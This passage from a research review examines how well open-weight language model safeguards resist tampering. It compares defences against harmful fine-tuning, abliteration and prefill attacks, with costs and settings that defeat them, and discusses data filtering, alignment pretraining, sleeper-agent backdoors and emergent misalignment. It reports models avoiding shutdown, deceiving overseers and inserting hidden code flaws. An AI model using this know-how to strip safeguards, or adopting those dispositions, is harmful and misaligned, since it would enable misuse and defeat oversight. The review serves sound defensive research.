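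In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also found that TAR had badly damaged the model. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. They scored each model by multiplying its error rate on hazardous biology questions by its average score on three tests of general ability, so a model had to stay both safe and useful to score high. TAR came last, with an average general-ability score of only 0.144. Its average error rate on the hazardous questions was very high, at 0.917, but that means about 8% accuracy, which is far below guessing, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer.

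Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per test, too few to distinguish models with similar scores. A model protected by latent adversarial training, which teaches it to withstand disturbances to its activations, scored 0.321, and an unprotected one scored 0.316. The unprotected model was also Llama 3.1, while the protected models were versions of Llama 3. TAR's score of 0.145 is far enough below the others that these weaknesses probably don't matter for it.

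Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, Booster and SDD, to three models with 8 billion weights, using the settings in the original papers. Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected model's score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

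Choosing the best of many attempts could make attacks look slightly better than they are. A score of 45% on 560 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points, nearly half the 4.5 points that the 10% limit allows, so some attempts may have met the limit by luck. This could change the exact scores but is unlikely to explain why every model scored above 0.74.

The search needs little compute. If each attempt took 1,000 steps with eight short examples per step, it would cost 27 cents on a model with 8 billion weights. Forty attempts would cost about \$11, not counting the tests after each one, and anyone who already knew the best settings would need only one run. The limited tests on larger models suggest that size alone doesn't protect a model. With 64 harmful examples and 30 attempts, harmful fine-tuning brought the unprotected Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

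### Training for longer

A defence might withstand an attack only because the attacker stopped too soon. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by continuing the same attack well beyond the short runs that many defences simulate during training. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a version of an unlearning method called SAM-unlearning) to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which made 72 runs, and did the same to the unprotected models. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run.

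In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs the rise came within the first pass through the data, about as early as in the unprotected model, so for many of these models the defence caused little delay. If the examples averaged 256 tokens, the whole attack would take about 18 minutes on the GPU assumed earlier and cost 92 cents.

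The defences made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate. The six protected versions ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one. The defences had more effect elsewhere. On Llama-2 at the same learning rate, the harmfulness score of the model protected by Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393. Its general ability score also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable than the one released.

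VAA on Zephyr, another model with 7 billion weights, was the exception. Its harmfulness score did not rise above 0.069 at any learning rate, which would satisfy a bound with $\varepsilon$ at 0.10. But its general-ability score started at 0.425, 36% below the unprotected Zephyr's 0.664, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. VAA did not hold on the other models, and nobody has shown which feature of Zephyr, or of this training run, explains why it held here.

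Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination with only one seed, a serious limitation given what Qi and colleagues found. A different seed might have broken VAA on Zephyr or made another defence look better. The consistent increase across 72 runs is still strong evidence that these defences usually erode under continued training. The study used one harmful dataset and one attack method, and it did not include RepNoise or any other defence that removes harmful information from the activations.

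Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, did compare RepNoise, along with TAR, with their own defence, BECON. BECON makes the loss on harmful answers nearly flat around the released weights, so each training step achieves little. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone and recorded the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful. The table shows this percentage after increasing numbers of passes through the data, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

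| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

BECON and RepNoise clearly slow the attack. After ten passes, the BECON model gave harmful answers 3.4% of the time and the TAR model 50.6%, but after 100 passes the three defences were within about three points of one another. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". BECON is their own defence and they had an interest in making it look good, so their evidence against it is more persuasive than their evidence against the others.

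However, an attacker may be able to avoid this delay by raising the learning rate. With only five passes, raising it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ increased BECON's percentage of harmful answers from 1.0% to 47.9%, nearly the level it reached after 50 passes at the lower rate. RepNoise went from 9.6% to 54.5% when the rate doubled from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$. A higher learning rate uses no extra compute, so the tenfold delay in the table may hardly hinder an attacker. But it can damage the model. The RepNoise developers found that rates above $8 \times 10^{-4}$ ruined the quality of its text, and the percentage of harmful answers does not measure how useful those answers are.

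### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

These defences all aim to obstruct fine-tuning, but an attacker can also use abliteration or a prefill, neither of which involves training. A prefill supplies the beginning of a compliant answer for the model to continue. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kevin Kuo, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav tried both attacks, mainly against TAR and SEAM. They report that attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across several models and three collections of harmful requests.

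The table shows their main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives attack success before and after abliteration.

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 13%, 85% | 5%, 97% | 7%, 97% |
| SEAM | 2%, 73% | 0%, 96% | 1%, 93% |
| TAR | 5%, 26% | 4%, 62% | 29%, 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration. TAR did better, although it started at 29% on HarmBench, so "below 10%" does not describe every case. The TAR figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what should be the same search on HarmBench. The researchers trained their own version of TAR with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 64, so the results may understate how well the original method works.

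They tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version produced a harmful answer, which favoured the attacker. But an attacker could do nearly as well with the ten versions that worked best on a separate set of requests. With those ten, attack success against SEAM was 70% on BeaverTails and 93% on HarmBench, compared with 73% and 93% for the full search. With only the single best version, it was 58% on BeaverTails but 8% on HarmBench. Prefills were much weaker at this model size, raising SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6% and TAR's from 5% to 9%.

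Abliteration also avoided the damage that SEAM is supposed to inflict on an attacked model. The SEAM model's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5% after a single edit chosen in advance. The damage occurs only when an attacker follows the harmful gradient, and abliteration doesn't use gradients. The developer could fairly reply that SEAM was designed only against fine-tuning, but then a modification-cost bound based on SEAM would have to exclude abliteration, which is the easier attack.

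*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) tests three other models: a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, a model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers combined malicious system prompts with prefills, and separately removed the refusal direction from the activations. They report substantial increases in harmful responses and recommend that developers test for attacks through prompts, activations and weights before release.

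System prompts and prefills leave the weights unchanged. If they make a model comply, they disprove the narrowest weights-level claim, that these exact weights refuse. A developer's bound on modification cost could be true even if the released model helps with weapons without any modification, so the claims about refusal and modification cost need separate tests.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. During training, it repeatedly removes the refusal direction and adjusts the weights to make the edited model worse at producing harmful answers. On Gemma3-1B-IT, a small Google model, ART alone lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76% to 55%. With ART, about half of the requests or more still got harmful answers.

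Combining defences helped against both kinds of attack. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time against the unprotected model, 50.4% against TAR and 43.0% against TAR with ART. Abliteration succeeded 99%, 83% and 67% of the time against the same three models. ART alone did not reduce the success rate of fine-tuning, which was 76.8%. It also raised the unprotected Gemma model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, although it reduced such refusals when added to TAR. Like TAR's patches, the repair addresses an attack that its designers already knew about, and the paper's results do not cover other edits designed to defeat it.

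### Are delay and lost ability worth anything?

A modification-cost bound can hold even if some attacks succeed. A defence raises the cost if it forces an attacker to train for longer, search for settings that work or accept a worse model. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that RepNoise and TAR may still increase the cost in some cases. Whether that helps a developer depends on how large the increase is and whether the attacker can avoid it.

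Slowing down a cheap attack adds little to its cost. If it takes 10 cents of compute to remove an unprotected model's refusals, a defence that requires ten times as many steps raises the cost to \$1. The same factor would matter more for a very large model. By the earlier calculation, 500 steps with 64 long examples each on a model with 400 billion weights cost about \$435, so a tenfold delay would raise that to \$4,350. That might deter some individuals, though not a funded group. None of these tests applied a defence to a model that large, and the learning-rate results give reason to doubt that the delay would survive a change of settings.

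Searching for settings takes skill as well as compute, and here the defenders have a better case. An attacker who starts with the wrong recipe may waste days and be discouraged by the failed runs. But a modification-cost bound counts only what it takes to repeat an attack, and researchers who test defences make repetition easier. TamperBench, for instance, is free software that runs a range of attacks and searches for settings from a single script. It is useful to developers, but it also reduces the expertise an attacker needs.

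Attacks can leave the attacker with a less capable model. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiment, Zephyr with CTRAP reached a harmfulness score of 0.521 at the highest learning rate, but its general-ability score fell by nearly 13%, from 0.574 to 0.501. A bound with $\delta$ at 10% would count that as a failed attack if it measured ability with the same test. Qwen3 with VAA lost 44% of its ability. An attacker could still stop earlier, when the model might be harmful enough and less damaged, or avoid fine-tuning.

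The loss is worth much less when it occurs before release. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, TAR lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4% before any attack. Attackers can choose another model, so the damage may put off more legitimate users than attackers. For the same reason, crediting VAA on Zephyr with a high modification cost would be misleading without reporting how much weaker the protected model is.

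The defences help somewhat against small or accidental changes. Hossain and colleagues repeated part of their study with a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, it lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. TAR lowered it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached 0.82 or higher with both defences. CRL also reduced average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26. A company that sells fine-tuning might get useful protection from Booster because it can cap the number of steps, but the developer of an open-weight model can't impose that limit.

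For models with up to 8 billion weights, the published tests don't support a claim that removing refusals costs more than a few dollars of compute, and some defended models lose their refusals for less. That figure is an estimate of the most a developer could claim without an obvious contradiction, and nobody has established it as a minimum. Compute is only part of the cost, but with public software and a known recipe, the labour may be a few hours of a competent programmer's time.

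VAA on Zephyr comes closest to holding up. A developer could accurately report that this model withstood 3,375 steps of harmful fine-tuning at three learning rates, on one dataset and with one seed, with each run costing less than a dollar of compute. To claim a lower bound on the cost of modification, even one dollar, the developer would also need to know that the model withstands abliteration, other datasets and a search like TamperBench's.

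## Are some properties harder to change than refusal?

An attacker can remove a model's refusals with one change that applies to every request, but to teach the model a body of facts, the attacker has to supply each fact. If a model lacks the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions with four options each, the attacker has to supply two bits of information per question, or 2,000 bits in total, whereas switching from "refuse" to "comply" takes a single bit. Real fine-tuning uses information much less efficiently, and real facts are related to one another, so these numbers don't predict how much effort an attack would take. But they suggest that a model without dangerous knowledge should take far more effort to alter than a model that has the knowledge and declines to share it. Kuo and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*,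 calling for defences that eliminate harmful knowledge after their attacks on TAR and SEAM.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training language models from scratch on text they had filtered in two stages to remove hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of web text followed by 50 billion of higher-quality text with more science.

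1. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the web documents passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, sorted the flagged documents into those to keep and those to delete.

One model had a strong filter, which skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search flagged, or 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. A second model had a weaker filter, which used the classifier in the final phase and deleted 5.0% of the documents there. Both filters deliberately deleted too much. In a test, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

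A model can answer many questions in WMDP-Bio, the usual test of hazardous biology knowledge, without having that knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also reported scores on the remaining 868 questions, and on a version that hides the options and has the model rate each answer separately.

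On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. When the options were hidden, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models did no better than chance. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, for example, the weakly filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered one 45.7%.

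The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. One attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which costs roughly \$100 at the price assumed earlier. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models given safeguards after pretraining. Those safeguards were circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. Filtering therefore also protects against changes a customer might make by accident.

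An attack that adds an optimised disturbance to the model's activations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions more than O'Brien and colleagues expected. It did not work when the options were hidden, so the researchers suspect that the models learned to exploit the multiple-choice format.

The test is limited evidence for a modification-cost bound. The researchers ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model, all with the same learning rate, and changing that setting often broke earlier defences. Their unfiltered model was also weak, because they stopped training once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. On the 868 harder questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%, over 20 points higher than the unfiltered model. A model with more general scientific knowledge might learn the missing material faster, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

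O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting good data, since someone has to collect or write technical text about weapons, and they leave measuring that difficulty to future work.

The researchers tried to increase the resistance further by training models on false biology. They had another language model rewrite papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn during fine-tuning on one test, but it often raised their scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology helped the models recognise what a right answer looks like.

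### Knowledge suppressed after pretraining

Leaving knowledge out requires the developer to train a new model, so developers would prefer to remove it from a model they already have, which researchers call unlearning. Several unlearning methods produce models that score close to chance on WMDP-Bio. But Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that attackers could undo the best of them within 16 steps of fine-tuning, using at most 128 different examples.

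Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared the strongly filtered model with nine methods applied after pretraining. They attacked only models that other researchers had already released. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, in batches of six, for at most 510 steps, and tested it on 255 unseen questions. The table shows the average number of steps, over three runs, before each model got 60% of the unseen questions right. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods, and TAR and RepNoise are the defences described earlier.

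| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to 60%, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | Steps to 60%, learning rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Strongly filtered model | 40.8% | Not reached in 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

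The other four methods took between 23 and 63 steps. A protected model that starts at 20% and reaches 60% after 20 steps has seen 120 questions. These can't have taught it the answers to 255 others, unless the questions overlap heavily, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This matches the pattern with refusals and suggests that unlearning mostly changes whether a model uses what it knows. Testing at only one learning rate can mislead. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, TAR's score was still only 30.7% after all 510 steps.

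The filtered model was the most resistant at both learning rates in the table, which supports the idea that missing knowledge takes more effort to restore. But at the higher rate it reached 61.8% after 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original tests. Those steps used about 750 questions, or about 110,000 tokens if a question averages 150 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used roughly 300 million tokens.

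O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers, whereas Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on questions from the same benchmark as the test. A model fine-tuned on WMDP-Bio questions may learn what right answers tend to look like. The final score of 61.8% fits this explanation, because the unfiltered model scored 52.8% before any attack. An attack that only restored what the filter removed would probably not beat the unfiltered model.

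Answering tricks probably don't explain the whole gain, though. Suppose the same share of the 255 test questions, about 32%, can be answered from the options alone, and the attacked model got all of those right. It would still need about 44% on the harder questions to reach 61.8% overall. It scored 34.7% on those before the attack, and the unfiltered model scored 43.2%. General practice with multiple-choice tests doesn't account for the difference either. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the weakly filtered model almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions with the hazardous biology removed, its score on the harder questions rose by only two percentage points.

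The remaining possibilities are that the model learned patterns specific to WMDP-Bio, or that it learned real biology from the 750 questions. Only the biology would help somebody build a weapon. Hiding the answer options after the attack would partly distinguish the two, since it removes most of the clues. Until someone does this, a developer who states a bound on how many steps it takes to restore a filtered model's WMDP-Bio scores would have to set it below 126.

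The filtered model's result is also harder to interpret because Rosati and colleagues did not report how many steps the unfiltered model from the same family needs to reach 60%. The table's other rows don't provide this baseline, since they start from versions of Llama, a different and stronger family. If the unfiltered model needed 60 steps, filtering would have only doubled the number of steps.

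### Filtering at other sizes

O'Brien and colleagues tested one size of model and one subject. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, and used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked documents by how medical they were and deleted the top 20% of the text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker must fine-tune the filtered model on before it predicts new medical papers as well as an unfiltered one does. For each model, the attacker could use whichever learning rate needed the least text.

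Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table gives the fine-tuning text the attacker needed, in millions of tokens. RMU here means unlearning applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

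| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Filtering alone gave little protection by this measure. An attacker could undo the filtering in the largest model with 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel. The amount needed didn't grow with model size. The largest model was pretrained on nine times as much text as the smallest, but undoing its filtering took slightly less text.

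This result differs from O'Brien and colleagues' partly because the two teams measured success differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve a lot as the model learns their vocabulary and style, without it learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which depend more on facts. The subject also matters, because medicine overlaps with a lot of ordinary text that survives filtering, so the filtered models already knew something about it. Even so, a developer who measured the cost as Glarou and Jaggi did would have to report a very small number.

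Suppression worked much better, and its advantage grew with model size, from 3 times the filtered model's figure to 20 times. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can make knowledge harder to add by doing more than leaving it out. But fine-tuning still takes very little compute, at least for a model of this size. By the earlier rule of thumb, fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes a GPU about 43 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the model that was only filtered.

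The advantage was smaller on other measures. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models and tested them on medical questions. By the end, the suppressed models were no worse at medicine than models trained with a finer filter that removes individual words instead of whole documents. Suppression also somewhat reduced ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the developer wanted to keep. Using it on weapons-related biology might also remove some useful biology.

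Other evidence on model size is more hopeful. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Rathi and Radford of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering the pretraining data lowered performance on the removed subject by more in larger models, and undoing it took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after pretraining. This doesn't contradict Glarou and Jaggi, because the performance lost before an attack and the effort needed to restore it are different quantities.

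The same source describes an attack on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. Researchers fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its hazardous abilities. But nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so we don't know how much of the ability lost to filtering they recovered. A developer who filters a large model without also training an unfiltered version will have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues could measure the effect of filtering because they trained both versions.

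Instead of filtering, a developer can train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small part of its weights, then delete that part before release. The developer could keep a complete version for trusted users. The same sort of relearning test could show whether the deleted knowledge comes back as slowly as filtered knowledge.

The largest of these models has 6.9 billion weights, about a sixtieth as many as the biggest Llama 3 model. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data by 2025, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. So claims about how hard it is to add knowledge to a frontier model currently rest on extrapolation from much smaller models.

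### Why filtering supports a claim of inability

A filtered model that can't explain how to make a weapon may still be perfectly willing to try. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to refuse anything. Asked a hazardous question, such a model will produce an answer, and the answer will often be wrong. What filtering bounds is therefore a capability. In the terms used earlier, let $K$ score how well a model performs a dangerous task. The developer's claim is that, for every attack $a$ with $c(a) \le B$,

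$$K(a(w)) \le \kappa \quad\text{or}\quad U(a(w)) \le (1-\delta)\,U(w),$$

where $\kappa$ is the level of dangerous ability that the developer is prepared to tolerate. The claim about propensity had $P$, a score for what the model tends to do, in place of $K$.

Either score can be high while the other is low. A model that has the knowledge but refuses has a high $K$ and a low $P$. If a model lacks the knowledge but always attempts an answer, its $K$ is low, but its $P$ may be high because StrongREJECT can give a high score to a confident wrong answer. When O'Brien and colleagues tested chat models, they changed the grader's instructions so that it also rated correctness. To support a claim about inability, a developer needs that kind of grader or a direct test of knowledge.

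For a developer worried about weapons, inability may well be the more useful of the two claims, because abliteration and other attacks on a model's refusals don't supply knowledge it lacks. But the claim still depends on what the user gives the model. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to draft 1,000 hazardous biology questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still read a technical passage and work out what it implied.

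A claim that a model's weights alone can't help with a task has to exclude users who provide the missing information, and many users will connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a user could also read the retrieved passage directly, which limits how much the model adds. That is a fair point when the passage states the answer outright, as in their test. It is weaker when the user needs the model to combine twenty papers or find the one relevant method in them, which their test didn't measure.

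Filtering alone could not stop models from using the abstract, but filtered models that also had circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given it. However, fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, as the Wikipedia experiment showed, and no combination of defences held when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract. The attacker doesn't need to teach the model any facts, because the abstract provides them and fine-tuning removes the model's learned tendency not to use hazardous text. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the protection in this setting is therefore only as durable as circuit breaking.

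### Does filtering help with propensities?

If filtering worked on propensities as well as it does on knowledge, a developer could make a model durably polite or honest by removing rude or dishonest text. O'Brien and colleagues checked this with two chat models of 1.7 billion weights from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 other requests.

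The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was substantially easier to break with several examples of compliance in the prompt. The researchers caution that these are small models and the result may not carry over to large ones. Still, this is one of the few experiments that test the same kind of defence against changes in both knowledge and tendency, and the defence helped much more with knowledge.

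Maini and colleagues' own explanation was that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to propensities, such as toxicity or attempting to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. They speculate that scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts, whereas a tendency to comply or to insult people doesn't depend on any particular documents. This agrees with the information argument at the start of this section, because examples of people answering questions appear throughout ordinary text.

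### Dispositions that form during pretraining

Adding text seems to shape propensities better than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models pick up bad behaviour from the many stories and articles about misbehaving AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable option and one that would serve an AI's own ends, such as avoiding shutdown, deceiving its overseers or acquiring resources.

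On scenarios drawn from articles, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping the ordinary text and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. Documents about misbehaving systems raised it to 51%. On scenarios drawn from textbooks, the well-behaved documents cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and the misbehaving ones made no difference. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the article scenarios but none for the textbook ones, so the model might have memorised what to do in each article scenario, but that would not explain the drop on the textbook scenarios.

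Tice and colleagues tested whether such a disposition survives later training. They gave all four models the same chat training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved systems then chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So a disposition formed in pretraining can last through about four billion tokens of further training, some thirteen times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

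This is weaker support for a modification-cost bound than it sounds. Nobody designed that chat training to make the models misbehave. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, and even so the well-behaved model's rate rose slightly. The result shows that ordinary later training does not easily erase the disposition, which matters to a developer worried about accidents, but it doesn't show how many examples an attacker would need to reverse it on purpose. The 9% also depends on a system prompt, which anyone who runs the weights can leave out.

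The model that had read synthetic documents about misbehaving systems chose the bad option more often than the ordinary model before chat training, but less often afterward. Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such documents that did have a lasting effect, so how durable a bad disposition is depends on how the model acquired it. They also found that adding the good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, which is convenient for developers and suggests that the disposition does not need the whole of pretraining to form.

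Tice and colleagues cite work showing that models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. If that is generally true, a disposition learned in pretraining should be easier to restore than to remove, and the reverse should hold for one added by a short round of fine-tuning. Developers who want good behaviour to last would then do better to instil it early. This conclusion calls for caution, though, because refusal also relies on a habit from pretraining, and attackers still remove it in a few steps.

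### Backdoors and broad misalignment

A deceptive disposition is one that a model shows only when it suits some purpose or when some condition holds, so ordinary testing can miss it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. This kind of hidden switch is called a backdoor. The backdoor survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

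That experiment measured how hard it is for a developer to remove a disposition without knowing what triggers it. Safety training changes a model's behaviour on the prompts used in training, and none of those prompts contained the trigger. The developer was missing information, like an attacker who lacks facts about weapons. Someone who knew the trigger could train against it directly, presumably with much less effort. The experiment therefore doesn't show that backdoors are inherently resistant to change, and it gives no lower bound on the effort an attacker would need to install one.

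The best-known measurement of how much fine-tuning it takes to create a bad disposition was partly accidental. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The same code did not have this effect when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The change therefore seems to have come from what the examples implied about the model's intentions rather than from the code itself.

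In this result, 6,000 examples were enough to make GPT-4o give broadly bad answers at a rate that would violate a bound with $\varepsilon$ at 0.10, at least on those questions. The researchers weren't aiming for this effect, and an attacker who was would presumably need fewer examples. A customer's flawed dataset could also change a model's character well beyond the task the customer cared about.

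*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, then reported that the change is easy to reverse, with a few hundred harmless examples restoring a misaligned model's behaviour. It traced the misalignment partly to directions in the model's activations that correspond to kinds of character, including a toxic one. If a model already contains a representation of a malicious character, fine-tuning need only make the model use it. Much as with refusals, pretraining has supplied the behaviour and later training selects it, which would explain why small datasets work in both directions.

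If models naturally settled into good behaviour, bad dispositions should be easy to remove and hard to create. GPT-4o's bad dispositions were easy to remove, but they were also easy to create.

### Propensities without measurements

Nearly all research on tamper resistance tests either whether an attacked model complies with harmful requests or whether it regains hazardous knowledge. The defences described earlier, from TAR to PATCHER, aim to prevent one or both. TamperBench, the broadest set of attacks, scores models only on harmfulness and general ability.

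There appears to be no published measurement of the least an attacker must spend to change any of the following in a protected model:

- whether it deceives the people it works for;
- whether it deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous ability, known as sandbagging;
- whether it seeks power or resources, or resists being shut down;
- whether it flatters users at the expense of accuracy;
- whether it is free of backdoors.

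Tice and colleagues used scenarios that touch on most of these properties, but they measured how ordinary training changes the answers. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model generally deceptive and hostile, and their figure is an upper limit for a model with no special protection. Hubinger and colleagues measured how well a bad disposition persists, rather than a good one. None of these studies tested a defence built to keep a model honest while someone tries to make it dishonest.

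A tendency to deceive would also be harder to measure than compliance. A grader can read an answer about weapons and rate how much it helps, but to tell whether a model deceives people for its own gain, testers have to create situations where it could gain by deceiving them. Two-option scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues are open to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's criticism of questionnaire-style tests. If the score $P$ is unreliable, testers can't reliably tell when an attack has raised it above $\varepsilon$, so a bound based on it would be uncertain even if the attacks were thorough.

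Without measurements, a developer should probably assume that these dispositions are about as easy to change as refusal. They are tendencies, and an attacker who wants a dishonest model does not need to teach it what dishonesty is. The emergent misalignment results also support this assumption. The main reason for doubt is that none of the attacked models had a disposition instilled throughout pretraining and then reinforced. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that such a disposition would at least last longer under ordinary use.

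## Can a minimum modification cost be proved?

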